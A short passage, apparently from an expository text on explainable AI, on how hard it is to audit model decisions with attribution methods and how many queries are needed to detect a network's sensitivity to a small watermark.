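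The smaller the region, the more decisions the auditor needs, and with many features the regions are usually tiny. Suppose there are 30 independent, evenly spread features, and a rule applies to half of each feature's range. The region then contains about one input in a billion, so the auditor would need around a billion decisions to expect a single relevant one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that small regions make this kind of audit impractical in general. Their framework includes gradient-based methods and LIME but not Shapley values, which don't have a clear region.

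Auditors are in a much better position if they can choose the inputs. They can test whether a network responds to a watermark by changing the watermark and running the network again, without an attribution method. Assuming the output never changes faster than the input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output from a 10-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method works for testing a specific suspicion but not for searching a whole photograph.
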